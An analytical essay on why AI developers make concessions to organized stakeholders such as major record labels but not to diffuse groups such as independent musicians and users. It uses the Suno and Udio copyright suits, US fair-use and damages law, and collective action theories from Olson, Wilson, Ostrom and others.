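# Why AI developers defer to organized stakeholders and override diffuse ones

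## The groups AI affects, and what it means to accommodate them

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) affect many people who are not their customers. They train their systems on the work of writers and musicians, hire people to label data, and sell products that can do part of other people's jobs. Some of these groups have obtained money or rule changes from the developers, while others have obtained nothing, though their complaints were not obviously weaker.

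Music offers a close comparison. In June 2024 the three major record companies sued Suno and Udio, two services that generate songs from written descriptions, for copying their recordings. By the end of 2025 Universal Music Group and Warner Music Group had settled with Udio and agreed to license music to it, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Judge denies Sony Music bid to add over 30,000 recordings*. Warner had done the same with Suno. Independent musicians sued both services in June 2025 with much the same complaint. Their case against Suno was still at an early stage in August 2026, when a federal judge decided which claims could go forward, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Judge refuses to dismiss indie artist’s proposed class action against Suno*.

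One hypothesis is that developers accommodate groups that have an organization to act for them and override groups that don't. The music cases are consistent with this but don't establish it. The record companies sued a year before the independents, and fourteen months into their suits they had no settlement either. They also own very large catalogues, so a developer that cared only about getting the most useful music would have gone to them first, however well the independents had organized.

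The hypothesis would be weakened if diffuse groups often won something without first acquiring a body to act for them, or if developers regularly turned away well-organized groups with decent claims. It would be much less interesting if organized groups did no better than unorganized ones with equally strong legal claims and equally valuable work. Delay is weaker evidence, because organized claimants wait too. In October 2026, Suno was asking a court to pause the labels' second suit, which covers more than 60,000 recordings, until a ruling in the first, according to PayAuthors' *Suno asks the court to pause the labels' second suit* (2026). Sony Music, the third major label, was also still suing Udio that year, which Music Business Worldwide describes as a deliberate bet that a court ruling will set the standard for the industry.

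### How developers reach outside groups

Training is the most contested kind of contact. A generative model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called weights, which start out random. The developer repeatedly runs examples through the network, measures how well it does, and adjusts the weights slightly to improve the result. This involves copying the examples, and copyright gives the owner of a work the exclusive right to copy it, so a developer who trains on copyrighted works without a licence needs a legal defence.

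In the United States, the main exception to copyright is fair use, which allows some copying without permission. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025) sets out the four factors that a judge weighs: the purpose and character of the use, the nature of the work, how much of it the defendant took, and the effect on the work's market or value. Judges have no formula for combining these factors, and the defendant bears the burden of proof. The Office received more than 10,000 comments on AI and copyright, and the commenters split sharply on fair use. The venture capital firm a16z warned that liability would kill or badly hamper the development of AI models. The Association of American Publishers replied, in effect, that letting developers train on books for free forces authors to subsidize their own competition.

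As of November 2026, American courts had not settled whether AI developers may train models on copyrighted works without a license, according to *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (Williams, 2026). That month, a Manhattan judge was preparing to consider the question in the combined suits against OpenAI and Microsoft. The two companies argue that their models learn from works without reproducing them, while the publishers call the training unlicensed copying that yields competing products (Hendrix, 2026, *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*). On 29 September 2026, an appeals court ruled for Thomson Reuters, the owner of the legal database Westlaw, against ROSS Intelligence, a startup that had used Westlaw's case summaries to build a rival search tool. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) sharply criticizes the decision. The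 ruling's reach is uncertain because the judges stressed that this was not a generative AI case, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*.

A developer's potential losses depend heavily on statutory damages, which the law sets for each infringed work and which an owner can claim without proving any loss. *17 U.S.C. § 504. Remedies for infringement* lets a court award between $750 and $30,000 per work, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. Sony had 333 recordings in its case against Udio, which puts the maximum at about $50 million. Music Business Worldwide reports that the judge refused Sony's request to add another 30,442, which would have raised the maximum to about $4.6 billion. Owners can generally claim statutory damages only if they registered the work before the infringement began. A musician working alone can easily miss this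 step, which a record company's legal department handles routinely.

Different laws apply to imitating a person's voice or likeness. Houghton (2026) reports in *16 Artists Join Suno Class Action As Judge Denies Dismissal* that in November 2026 sixteen musicians and estates joined a suit against Suno that Jason Isbell, David Lowery and two others had begun in August. They rely on state laws that protect a person's name and image, and on an Illinois law about biometric data. Suno says it built its newest model only from licensed music. The plaintiffs allege that the model still accepts their names as prompts, so that typing "Franz Nicolay" produces the accordion-led folk-punk Nicolay is known for. Suno answers that its models turn an artist's name into a general description of musical characteristics. No court has decided who is right. If the musicians are right, a developer with a valid licence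 from a record company can still owe something to the singer.

A developer can also replace people's labour without copying their work. A session guitarist may lose work to a model that never processed any of their playing, and copyright doesn't help in that case. One artist told the U.S. Copyright Office that unregulated AI tools were "actively threatening my ability to get jobs in my field". *Secondary Stakeholders in AI* (Ajmani, Abdelkadir and Chancellor, 2025) classes the Hollywood writers who struck over AI as secondary stakeholders, people who influence AI systems and are affected by them but have no direct contract with them.

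Data workers have a contract, though often with a subcontractor rather than the developer. They tag images, write sample answers and rate model outputs, and their ratings directly shape how a language model behaves. In pretraining, the long first phase, the developer trains a model to predict the next word across a vast body of text. The pretrained model can continue a text, but it does not reliably answer questions or refuse dangerous requests. So the developer asks workers which of two answers is better, trains a second model to predict their choices, and adjusts the language model until the second model scores its answers highly.

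Some developers also write a behaviour document that describes how their models should act, such as OpenAI's Model Spec or Anthropic's constitution. The document can guide human raters, and the developer can also have AI systems use it to write and grade training examples. This work is part of alignment, the effort to make an AI system pursue intended goals and values, and it raises the question of whose goals and values those are. The raters have limited influence because they follow the developer's instructions.

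Finally, users are affected when a developer changes a product they rely on. As part of its deal with Warner, Suno said it would retire its existing models, end downloads for free accounts and cap them for paying ones, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Warner Music Group strikes ‘landmark’ deal with Suno*. From September 2026, even paying subscribers could not release or sell a song in their own library until they had used one of their downloads on it. Users were not a party to the deal, so another group gained partly through their loss.

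### Organized and diffuse groups

An organized group has a standing body that can decide, spend money and make commitments for its members. A diffuse group is made up of many people who share an interest but each have only a small stake in it, and no body acts for them. Most groups fall somewhere in between, and having more members does not by itself make a group more organized.

The major record companies are highly organized. There are three of them, each has managers who can sign a contract, and their trade association, the Recording Industry Association of America, coordinated the 2024 lawsuits. Suno's users are far less organized. The company says more than 100 million people have used the service, but a download cap inconveniences most of them too little to justify hiring a lawyer.

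Independent musicians fall between the organized and the diffuse stakeholders, and some are better represented than others. Some record for labels that belong to Merlin, a body that licenses music on behalf of independent labels and that reached a deal with Udio in January 2026. Others have no such body. Tony Justice, who leads the June 2025 suits, is a full-time truck driver with one song that listeners have streamed more than eight million times. Justice sued with a label and a publishing company, and only the lawyers act for the wider group. The independents with a licensing body got a deal while Justice was still in court, which fits the hypothesis, although Merlin's members may also have had more valuable music to offer.

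One legal way for a group to move along this scale is the class action, a lawsuit that a few people bring on behalf of many with similar claims. It makes small claims worth a lawyer's time because the fee comes out of the combined sum. But a federal judge must first certify the class, which means finding, among other things, that its members are numerous, that their claims raise common questions and that the people suing will represent the rest fairly. Certification is harder than usual in copyright cases because someone may have to establish who owns each work. Until a judge certifies the class, the people suing cannot bind anyone else.

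Justice's suits had not passed that point in the summer of 2026. The suit against Udio had partly survived a motion to dismiss in May, according to Bloomberg Law's *Case* (2026), and the suit against Suno did so in August. The wait can last years. Visual artists sued Stability AI and Midjourney, which make image generators, in January 2023, and the hearing on certifying their class is now set for 29 September 2027, after the artists themselves requested a postponement, according to PayAuthors' *Judge Orrick pushes the class certification and summary judgment hearing* (2026). Even a certified class is a weak form of organization. Its members do not elect the people who speak for them, and when the case ends, no organization remains that could negotiate the next one.

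Collective bargaining creates a more durable arrangement. Workers choose a union, which negotiates pay and conditions for all of them. In the United States, most private employers must bargain in good faith with a union chosen by a majority of their workers, and the workers can strike if the talks fail. This right belongs to employees, so it excludes most freelancers. The employer is also usually a company that uses AI rather than one that develops it. The Hollywood writers struck against film and television studios, so the terms they won bound the studios but not AI developers.

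### A ladder of responses

Developers answer outside groups in ways that differ in how much they give and in how easily they can take it back.

| Response | What the developer does | How easily the developer can reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| Ignoring | Goes ahead without asking the group | There is nothing to reverse |
| Consulting | Asks for the group's views, with no duty to act on them | There is nothing to reverse |
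| Changing a rule | Alters a policy or product, for example by seeking permission before use | Easily, unless a contract or court order fixes the rule |
| Paying | Compensates for past use, or buys a licence for future use | Not at all for money already paid, though licences expire |
| Sharing decisions | Gives the group a vote or veto over later choices | With difficulty, while the agreement lasts |

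The last three responses are concessions because the developer has changed something for the group's sake. A developer overrides a group when it goes ahead against the group's known or likely wishes without any concession, even if it consulted the group first. Consultation can even do harm. Ajmani and colleagues cite a review of projects that claimed to involve the public in AI. According to the review, many of the researchers had tried to "fix" participants' opinions instead of engaging with them, which critics call participation washing.

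Sherry Arnstein ranked civic processes on a ladder by how far they shifted power to citizens. Ajmani and colleagues adapt the ladder to AI, drawing on interviews with twelve researchers, developers, activists and data workers. Their version has three rungs, and each depends on the ones below it. People must first understand what they are part of, then be free to agree or refuse, and then have the agency to shape what comes of their participation. This is a sensible standard for how developers ought to treat people, but a poor description of what they do, because a company can pay someone whose consent it never sought, as Udio did in October 2025 when it settled with Universal over past copying.

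A single deal can also accommodate different groups to different degrees. In Suno's agreement with Warner, the record company got a licensing deal, which counts as payment. Artists and songwriters got an opt-in, meaning Suno needs their permission before it uses their names, voices or compositions in new AI-generated songs. The agreement also brought caps on users' downloads.

Sharing decisions is the hardest response to verify from outside, since companies like to call any contract a partnership. Universal Music Group (2025) announced that it and Udio would "collaborate" on a new service, and that Udio would filter and fingerprint what users made in the meantime. The announcement mentions a "compensatory legal settlement" and new licences, but no decision on which Universal would have a vote or a veto. On that evidence, the deal is an example of payment and changed rules, not shared decisions.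 Payment is also hard to verify when it goes to an intermediary that bargains over other people's work. Warner Music Group (2025) said that its agreement with Udio "creates new revenue streams for artists and songwriters", but the money goes to Warner first, and they receive it only if Warner passes it on.

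## Why some groups organize and others do not

Independent musicians far outnumber record companies, and most of them would probably gain from a body that sued and negotiated for them all. But the economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that groups like this usually won't found one, even when many of their members are angry. In his account, people who share a goal won't contribute to reaching it, even if they would all be better off, unless the group is small or something besides the goal gives each of them a reason to contribute.

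### The price of a shared benefit

Organizations provide what Olson calls collective goods, which nobody can feasibly withhold from the rest of a group once one member has them. A court ruling that developers need a licence to train on recordings would be a collective good for musicians, because it would help them all, including those who had not helped pay for the lawsuit. Those musicians would be free riding, which means enjoying what a group wins without sharing the cost of winning it.

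Let V be the value of the good to the whole group, C the cost of obtaining it, and F the fraction of the group's gain that goes to one particular member. That member comes out ahead by paying the entire cost if

F × V > C, or, dividing both sides by V, F > C / V.

Suppose a developer's copying has cost a group $30 million, and a $3 million lawsuit would certainly recover the full loss for everyone affected.

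| | Three firms | 100,000 individuals |
|---|---|---|
| Total loss (V) | $30 million | $30 million |
| Cost of the lawsuit (C) | $3 million | $3 million |
| C / V | 1/10 | 1/10 |
| One member's share (F) | 1/3 | 1/100,000 |
| One member's loss (F × V) | $10 million | $300 |
| Result for a member who pays for the whole suit | Gains $7 million | Loses $2,999,700 |

The harm and the legal cost are the same in both columns, but any one of the three firms would sue, while none of the individuals would. With equal shares, the condition holds for groups of up to nine. In a group of ten, each member's $3 million share only just covers the cost.

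The 100,000 musicians could split the $3 million cost of the suit by paying $30 each, and each would get back $300. But $30 is a hundred-thousandth of the total, so whether the suit goes ahead hardly depends on any one payment. A musician who keeps the $30 still collects $300 if the others pay, and loses nothing if they don't. If everyone reasons this way, the musicians won't raise the money.

Olson argues that fear of setting a bad example would not lead a sensible musician to pay, because nobody would notice one missing payment among so many and change their plans. Loyalty does not bring in enough money either, even for national states, which can appeal to patriotism and a common culture. No major state in modern history has managed to support itself on voluntary contributions instead of taxes.

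Taxes are a much heavier burden than a $30 donation, though. Olson concedes in a footnote that people disregard very small burdens, which is how the book explains why people vote. Signing a petition or ticking an opt-out box takes about as much effort as voting, so the argument is much more persuasive about who will fund years of litigation than about who will object.

### Small groups, large groups and reasons to join

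Olson calls a group privileged if at least one member would gain even if it paid the whole cost. The three firms in the example form a privileged group because each could profitably sue alone.

Now suppose the suit has only a one-in-four chance of success. Each firm would recover $2.5 million on average, which is less than the $3 million cost, so none will sue alone. All three would gain if they paid $1 million each. But two firms would also gain if they paid $1.5 million each and the third paid nothing, so each firm has a reason to hold out, and if two of them do, the suit collapses. This is an intermediate group, in which no member will pay for everything but there are few enough members that each notices what the others do. The theory gives no definite prediction about whether such groups will reach an agreement.

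The 100,000 individuals are a latent group, one so large that no member's contribution makes a noticeable difference to any other member. At the same odds, each could expect $75 for a $30 contribution, yet none has a reason to pay. A larger group is also less likely to have a few members with enough at stake to cover the cost between them. Organizing it costs more too, since someone has to find the members, bargain over who pays and run an office.

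Even a group that does act tends to spend too little on its shared goal. Suppose another $1 million of expert evidence would add $2 million to what the three firms can expect to recover. The firms would gain by buying it together, but a firm that paid alone would get back only its third, about $667,000. When members' stakes are unequal, the one with the most to gain tends to pay a disproportionate share of the cost, which Olson describes as the "exploitation" of the great by the small.

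A latent group can still act if it has selective incentives, which are benefits only for members who contribute or penalties only for those who don't. The American Medical Association was a powerful lobby, but doctors also had nonpolitical reasons to join. Local medical societies helped members fight malpractice suits, and the association offered technical journals and instructive conferences. College professors had no comparable lobby. Olson attributes this to the separate learned societies that ran their journals and conferences, which left the professors' political association with little to offer. Labour unions relied more on compulsion, because they could press employers to hire only union members.

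So large lobbies are by-products of organizations that people join for other reasons. This may explain why some independent musicians had a representative when Udio wanted licences. Independent labels presumably join Merlin because it brings in money from ordinary music services. Once Merlin existed for that purpose, it could also negotiate with an AI developer.

Industries with few firms can organize without such help. Olson cites a count of 421 trade associations in the metal products industry, of which 153 had fewer than twenty members. By contrast, the groups the book calls forgotten, among them consumers, taxpayers and migrant farm workers, had urgent interests in common but no lobby. The pattern fits the theory but is a weak test of it, because almost every large organization offers its members something, if only a magazine, and a critic would struggle to find one that counts against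 the by-product explanation.

### Who stands on the other side

Olson's condition applies to one group at a time. The political scientist James Q. Wilson also asked who bears the cost if that group succeeds. He sorted policies by whether their benefits go to a few people or to many, and whether their costs fall on a few or on many. According to Contemporary Thinkers' *The Politics of Regulation*, he developed the idea most fully in the concluding chapter of a 1980 book of the same name, after sending students into government agencies to test theories he thought misguided. The main one was capture theory, the idea that regulators end up serving the industries they regulate.

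The table below adds an AI dispute of each type to the textbook examples in *Wilson/Lowi typology and examples* (2001), a Stanford business school slide.

| Benefits | Costs | Wilson's name | Textbook example | AI dispute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concentrated | Concentrated | Interest group politics | Telecommunications | The major labels' suits against Suno and Udio |
| Concentrated | Spread | Client politics | Rivers and harbors | Suno's caps on downloads, part of its deal with Warner |
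| Spread | Concentrated | Entrepreneurial politics | Closing loopholes | Tony Justice's suits on behalf of independent musicians |
| Spread | Spread | Majoritarian politics | Welfare increases | How readily a general-purpose chatbot should refuse risky requests |

In interest group politics, both sides have enough at stake to hire lawyers, and Wilson expected them to fight and bargain. Client politics meets less opposition, a pattern the economist Vilfredo Pareto had described decades earlier in a passage quoted in Esteban and Ray's *Collective Action and the Group Size Paradox* (2001). If a measure takes one franc from each of a thousand people and gives a thousand francs to one person, Pareto wrote, that person will work very hard for it and the thousand will resist weakly. Suno's download caps roughly fit this pattern, since Warner presumably wanted fewer machine-made songs competing with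 its catalogue and each user lost little.

In entrepreneurial politics, by contrast, many people would each gain a little from a measure and a few opponents would lose a lot. Wilson thought such a measure needs an entrepreneur, someone who takes up the cause of people who aren't paying for it. Lawyers play this part in class actions, where the prospect of a fee gives them a private reason to produce a collective good.

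In majoritarian politics, hardly anyone has a reason to organize, because the benefits and burdens are both spread widely. For example, a chatbot that refuses risky requests more often slightly protects and slightly annoys nearly everyone. Many questions about how a model should behave have similarly small, widespread effects, so a developer can often settle them without facing organized opposition.

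Gustavsson (1980), in *Types of Policy and Types of Politics*, calls Wilson's approach marginalist because it classifies a policy change by how the change concentrates or disperses costs and benefits. One company can therefore appear in more than one category. Warner took part in interest group politics when it sued Suno and in client politics when it obtained the download caps.

Wilson designed the typology for governments, and it fits companies less well. People harmed by a bad law can vote against the legislators who passed it, whereas Suno's users can only complain or leave. The evidence for the typology is also limited. *Models of Regulation*, DeLong's review of the 1980 book, describes nine authors writing about nine regulatory programmes and notes Wilson's admission that the agencies were not chosen systematically. The typology is a useful guide to where opposition will come from,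 but those nine cases can't establish how often it is right.

### Whether larger groups really do worse

Olson concludes that "the larger the group, the less it will further its common interests". In *The Paradox of Group Size in Collective Action*, the sociologists Oliver and Marwell (1988) argue that this holds only when the cost of a good rises with the number of people who share it. They imagine a university department whose members must share all their computer terminals. A $500 terminal gives its buyer a tenth of full access in a department of ten, but only a hundredth in a department of a hundred. A self-interested member would therefore buy one only if they valued full access at more than $5,000 in the small department, or more than $50,000 in the large one.

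For most political goals, the cost depends little on how many people benefit, a property economists call jointness of supply. A campaign for a new law, for example, costs about the same whether the law will help a thousand people or a million. Extra beneficiaries therefore add little to the cost, and each one might be willing to pay it. Oliver and Marwell give the example of connecting a computer centre to BITNET, an early academic network. If one user in a hundred has both the interest and the money to cover the fee, a centre with ten users has about a 10 percent chance of including such a person. The chance is about 60 percent with a hundred users, and a centre with a thousand almost certainly has one.

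The lawsuit's $3 million cost is also fixed, and the 100,000 individuals fail to sue only because each lost the same $300. If one of them were a star who had lost $4 million, that person would sue and the rest would benefit. The cost of an actual copyright class action is only partly fixed, since each additional work may raise another ownership question.

A larger group may need fewer contributors than a smaller one. Suppose users must raise $125 for a piece of software, and the average user is willing to give $5. If all users are willing to give the same amount, it takes 25 of them, whatever the size of the group. But if a few are much more generous than the rest, a larger group will contain more of these generous users, so fewer people can raise the full amount. Oliver and Marwell calculate that when generosity is moderately unequal, the smallest number of people who can raise the money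 falls from 15 in a group of 100 to 9 in a group of 1,000 and 7 in a group of 10,000. They call these people the critical mass.

Olson had considered the case of one member paying for something that millions enjoy, but dismissed it as "empirically trivial" because what large groups want normally costs more than any single member would gain. His disagreement with the sociologists is therefore partly factual. The suit over Suno's alleged imitation of musicians supports the sociologists. Jason Isbell and three others started it, and more musicians joined within months. They are a tiny fraction of the musicians whose names someone might type into the service, and if the case succeeds, it could help many who never joined.

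Oliver and Marwell agree with Olson that thousands of isolated people almost never send in small contributions of their own accord. A core forms only if its potential members can find one another, and if interested people were scattered at random across a large city, most would never meet. Very rich people tend to know other very rich people, which makes them easier to organize. The paper also offers a rival explanation for the success of small, wealthy groups, which is that they succeed because of their wealth rather than their size. If that is right, the record companies' small number matters less than their money.

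The evidence the two sociologists cite is at most suggestive. One study of the American riots of the 1960s found that the size of a city's Black population predicted disorder better than anything else, and another found that larger universities had more student protests. But a larger population will have more of almost everything, including riots and protests. The studies also count how often people acted without measuring whether acting got them what they wanted.

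### Rising costs and divisible prizes

The economists Esteban and Ray reach a similar conclusion in a different way. In their model, several groups compete for a prize, and a group's chance of winning equals its share of the total effort. Each member decides how much effort to contribute, taking everyone else's as given. The result depends on the kind of prize and on how quickly effort becomes painful.

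The prize can have a public part, which every member of the winning group enjoys in full, and a private part, which they must divide. If λ is the weight on the public part, P its value to each member, M the total value of the private part and N the number of members, then each member of the winning group receives

λP + (1 − λ)M / N.

A rule that developers need a musician's permission before imitating their voice is almost entirely public in this sense, because it can protect another musician without reducing anyone else's protection. A fixed settlement fund is private, since each extra claimant reduces the others' payments.

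Esteban and Ray also assume that each additional unit of effort requires a greater sacrifice than the one before. One reason is that people who give time have only 24 hours in a day, so each further hour takes the place of something more valuable to them. The other is that people who give money usually can't borrow it for lobbying, so each further dollar comes out of something they need more.

Suppose a group quadruples in size and the prize is a fixed sum of money, so that each member's share falls to a quarter. If the total cost of effort rises with its square, each member cuts their effort to a quarter, and the group's total stays the same. If it rises with the cube, each member only halves their effort, and the total doubles. If it rises more gently, with the power 1.5, each member cuts back to a sixteenth, and the total falls to a quarter. (These figures are for a group too small to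 affect the overall level of lobbying.)

The square is therefore the dividing line. When costs rise more steeply than that, larger groups win more often even if the prize is purely private. When they rise less steeply, a larger group needs some public benefit to come out ahead. The general condition is

θ ≥ 1 − α,

where θ is the fraction of each member's gain that comes from the public part. The term α measures how steeply costs rise: it is the percentage by which the cost of one more unit of effort goes up when effort goes up by one percent. It is 0 for a straight line and 1 for a square. If α is 0.5, for example, larger groups win more often as long as at least half of each member's gain is public. Olson's result is certain to hold for groups of every size only at the extreme, with a wholly private prize and a cost that doesn't steepen at all.

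Companies are probably closer to that extreme than individuals are. A record company can hire a tenth lawyer for about the price of the ninth, but a session musician who already gives every evening to a campaign can't easily find more time. Esteban and Ray expect poorer people to form large groups that contribute time, and richer people to form small groups that contribute money.

When a prize is purely private, each member of a large group ends up with less than each member of a smaller one, even if the large group is more likely to win. A musicians' campaign, for example, might beat a smaller rival but leave each musician with a negligible payment.

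A more serious limitation for this question is that the model has no start-up costs, so every small effort immediately improves the group's chances. This describes writing comments to the U.S. Copyright Office reasonably well, but it poorly describes a lawsuit, which achieves nothing until somebody has found the plaintiffs and paid a lawyer. The model also relies on the kind of individual effort that Oliver and Marwell think isolated people almost never make. Larger groups may well have the advantage the economists describe once they are active, and still have great difficulty starting.

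### Cooperation without a large stake

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom notes in *Collective Action and the Evolution of Social Norms* that Olson's claim that no self-interested person contributes to a public good without coercion or a special reward became known as the "zero contribution thesis". Ostrom spent much of her career documenting groups that don't fit it. Farmers, herders and fishers in many countries have managed shared pastures, canals and fishing grounds for generations, often without a government forcing them to. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule from 1517 barred villagers from sending more cows to the common summer pasture than they could feed over the winter.

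People in these communities were still self-interested. They typically knew who belonged, watched one another, and punished people who took too much, usually mildly at first. Olson could fairly call the punishments selective incentives. But making the rules and monitoring people is itself a collective good, which nobody should supply if the strict theory is right. In laboratory experiments, too, people often put some of their own money into a common pot when keeping it would pay better, though they tend to give less in later rounds if nobody can punish free riders.

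The size of such groups matters in a more complicated way than Olson supposed. *Group Size and Collective Action* examines 21 villages in the Indian Himalayas whose residents jointly monitor their community forests. Medium-sized villages monitored much better than small or large ones. The sample is small, but the poor results of the small villages are hard to reconcile with a theory in which fewer members should always help. They make more sense if monitoring requires a minimum level of resources that a very small village can't supply, a problem that Oliver and Marwell also raise.

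Ostrom's findings may apply only partly to AI. Villagers who share a forest meet regularly and can see who skipped a patrol. Illustrators whose pictures ended up in the same training set may live on different continents and never learn one another's names. A chatbot's users have even less contact with one another. Data workers in the same office are more like the villagers, at least until the contract moves elsewhere. The groups in the field cases also usually controlled access to the resource, whereas an AI developer that has already copied a million pictures doesn't need the illustrators' cooperation to keep using them.

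*Strength in Numbers* (Trumbull, 2012) makes the more radical objection that diffuse groups often don't need to overcome the problem of organizing. Trumbull argues that the main difficulty in influencing policy is legitimation, meaning persuading legislators that a demand serves the public better than industry's does. Weak interests manage this through what Trumbull calls legitimacy coalitions, which join activists with regulators or parts of industry around a story about the public interest, such as a promise of wider access to some good or protection from some harm. In the book's main cases, farm policy in Europe and drug policy in the United States, industry turned out to be less powerful than most people assume.

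If this is right, counting organizations is a bad way to predict who wins. A defender of Olson could answer that regulators and companies are already organized, so a diffuse group in a coalition with them is borrowing their organization. That seems correct, but it concedes that a diffuse group may win without solving its free-rider problem, and the by-product theory doesn't predict who will lend such a group an organization.

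The larger doubt is whether legitimacy influences AI developers as it does legislators. Developers don't stand for election, though they may fear regulators who answer to elected officials. Developers can also argue that their products widen access. When a16z warned the Copyright Office about the effects of liability, it presented the developers' interest as everyone's. Musicians can argue that they need protection from harm, but Suno can reply that millions of people who couldn't make music before now can.

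### Whom developers should expect to meet

None of these theories explains what a developer gains by sitting down to talk, but each implies a different guest list.

- **Olson:** industries with a few large firms, and larger groups whose members already belong to a body for other reasons, such as a union or a licensing agency. Unaffiliated freelancers and ordinary users should rarely appear.
- **Wilson:** whoever has a lot riding on the particular change. That means record companies when the subject is licensing, lawyers or campaigners when the claimants are scattered, and almost nobody when it is a chatbot's general conduct.
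- **Esteban and Ray:** large groups as well, if their members give time and want a rule that protects them all. They should have more success with consent rules than with money, at least for each member.
- **Oliver and Marwell:** a few rich, famous or unusually committed members of a large group who already know one another.
- **Ostrom:** people who deal with each other regularly and can see who is doing their share, so colleagues in one workplace before strangers on the internet.
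- **Trumbull:** the allies of a diffuse group, such as a regulator or a rival company, provided the wider public finds its cause legitimate.

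## What makes a developer concede

Olson's model helps predict which groups will pay for a lawyer, but a developer can still refuse what the lawyer asks for. A concession costs money or makes a product less attractive, so a developer that cares only about profit will concede only when it expects a refusal to cost more.

### The price of refusing

The inequality below puts this comparison into symbols. It is only an aid to exposition and comes from no published model. A developer concedes if

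K < p × b × (D + S + R).

K is the cost of the concession, and p is the chance that the group will act if the developer refuses. D is expected damages, the likely award multiplied by the chance that a court grants it. S is the value of anything the group could withhold, such as recordings the developer wants to license, and R is the harm from bad publicity or new regulation. The share of the threat that a deal would remove is b, which is close to 1 if the negotiators can bind everyone they speak for and close to 0 if thousands of others can still sue after the deal.

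Suppose the three firms in the earlier example have together lost $30 million, and so have the 100,000 individuals. Each group would have an even chance of recovering the full sum in court, so D is $15 million. For both groups, S is $6 million and R is $4 million.

| | Three firms | 100,000 individuals |
|---|---|---|
| Full threat (D + S + R) | $25 million | $25 million |
| Chance that the group acts (p) | 0.8 | 0.1 |
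| Share of the threat a deal removes (b) | 1 | 0.2 |
| Most the developer would give up | $20 million | $500,000 |

The developer would give the firms up to forty times as much for the same injury, because the firms are eight times as likely to act and a deal with them is five times as effective at ending the dispute.

Suppose lawyers for the individuals have filed a class action and a judge has certified it. The group is already acting, so p is 1, and a settlement would bind everyone who stays in the class, so b might be 0.9. The developer would then concede up to $22.5 million, slightly more than it would give the firms, although the individuals still have no lasting organization.

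The example gives both groups the same S and R to isolate the effect of organization. In practice, scattered people can rarely withhold anything together. K may differ too, because finding and paying 100,000 people costs more than paying three companies. A group's ability to bind its members matters more for payments than for product changes. If a developer blocks its model from drawing a cartoon character, the character's owner has less to complain about, even if no one signs a contract.

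### Power, legitimacy and urgency

In 1997, the management scholars Mitchell, Agle and Wood proposed a theory of stakeholder salience, the priority managers give to competing claims. They argued that a group's salience depends on how many of three attributes managers believe it has: power, legitimacy and urgency.

*Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) applies the theory to the networks of companies that supply one another with models, data and tools. It defines power as the ability to bring about an intended outcome, legitimacy as the rightfulness of an action under social norms, and urgency as how critical and time-sensitive a claim is. A group with all three can expect a quick response, while one with a legitimate and urgent claim but no power needs someone powerful to take up its cause. A freelance illustrator whose pictures a developer has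 copied is probably in the second position.

The inequality mostly describes power. Legitimacy affects it indirectly, because a claim that seems fair to judges and voters increases the expected damages or the risk of regulation. The inequality has no term for urgency, though urgency matters in practice. A developer has to decide faster about a fake video that is spreading today than about a complaint over training that finished two years ago.

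Organization is one of several sources of power, not one of the three attributes, and a rich individual or a group with a court judgment may have power without it. The theory is therefore compatible with the hypothesis but doesn't particularly support it. The theory is also hard to refute, since it doesn't specify how much power makes up for a lack of legitimacy. Hopkins and colleagues set legitimacy aside on the grounds that AI supply chains are too new for society to have settled whose claims are rightful.

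### Whom AI practitioners involve

In *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development*, Kallina, Bohné and Singh (2025) compared official advice on involving outsiders with what companies do. They analysed 56 guidance documents from 29 organizations, including governments, United Nations bodies and campaign groups. They then surveyed 130 people who work on AI systems and interviewed ten of them. Most of the survey questions were about one system that the respondent had worked on.

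Of the 29 organizations, 26 recommended involving stakeholders as a way to redistribute decision-making power. Only 11 percent of the practitioners gave a comparable reason, to give agency to the people a system affects. The most common reason, given by 58 percent, was to understand stakeholders' needs, which the interviewees generally linked to making something customers would buy. Legal requirements motivated 28 percent, but this group ranked them as their second most important reason.

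| Group | Practitioners who said their system affects it | Practitioners who involved it |
|---|---|---|
| Affected people who don't use the system | 32% | 11% |
| The general public | 28% | 4% |

By comparison, 58 percent had involved typical end users. One interviewee who had warned management about significant risks to a vulnerable group said managers would "do a bit" only once bad press threatened the company's numbers, which corresponds to a rise in R in the inequality.

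Kallina and colleagues conclude that commercial interests largely determine who is involved. They also found no significant difference in how often practitioners involved groups they expected to affect and groups they didn't. That result is weak for the general public, because 4 percent of 130 is only about five people. The sample is also limited because the researchers recruited 99 of the 130 through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and the participants were mostly men in the United Kingdom. The invitation mentioned stakeholder involvement, so it probably attracted people who favour it, and the public may be even less involved elsewhere. Few respondents are likely to work for the handful of companies that train the largest models.

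These findings fit poorly with the organization hypothesis. End users are usually a diffuse group, yet practitioners involved them more than any other outsiders, apparently because they bring in revenue. But users mostly tested prototypes after management had decided the system's purpose, and no interviewee described choosing that purpose with users or other affected people. On the ladder of responses, this is consultation rather than concession. The survey had no question about whether the groups had organized, so it can't show whether organized outsiders get more than customers do.

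### Four rival explanations

Organization increases p and b. The rival explanations attribute concessions to other parts of the inequality and can account for many of the same cases.

Legal entitlement is probably the most serious rival to organization as an explanation. Developers may pay the people who are likely to beat them in court, whether or not those people have a trade association. Entitlement may also explain why some groups are organized, since a licensing body can't exist unless its members own something to license. To separate the two explanations, one would compare groups with equally strong and well-documented claims, only one of which has a body to act for it. If both got similar terms at about the same time, the law would be a sufficient explanation. If a union won protection from a developer for members with no legal claim, organization would be the better explanation.

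A developer may also pay for whatever it can't get elsewhere. Only Disney can license Mickey Mouse, whereas a developer that loses access to one illustrator's landscapes can train on another's. On this view, the major record companies would get their deals even with much smaller legal departments. A good test would follow the same works before and after their owners set up a licensing body. The works would be no better, so a sudden offer from a developer would be evidence that organization matters. The test wouldn't fully separate the two explanations, because a single licence for a million pictures also saves the developer a million negotiations, which makes it worth more.

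Customers can also cost a developer money without coordinating. A million subscribers who cancel for their own reasons cost it as much revenue as a million who cancel in a boycott. Hopkins and colleagues note that large business customers can have notable influence over model providers, while individual consumers influence them through their combined behaviour. Cases in which customers want one thing and an organized group of outsiders wants the opposite are informative, because if customers usually prevail, demand matters more than organization.

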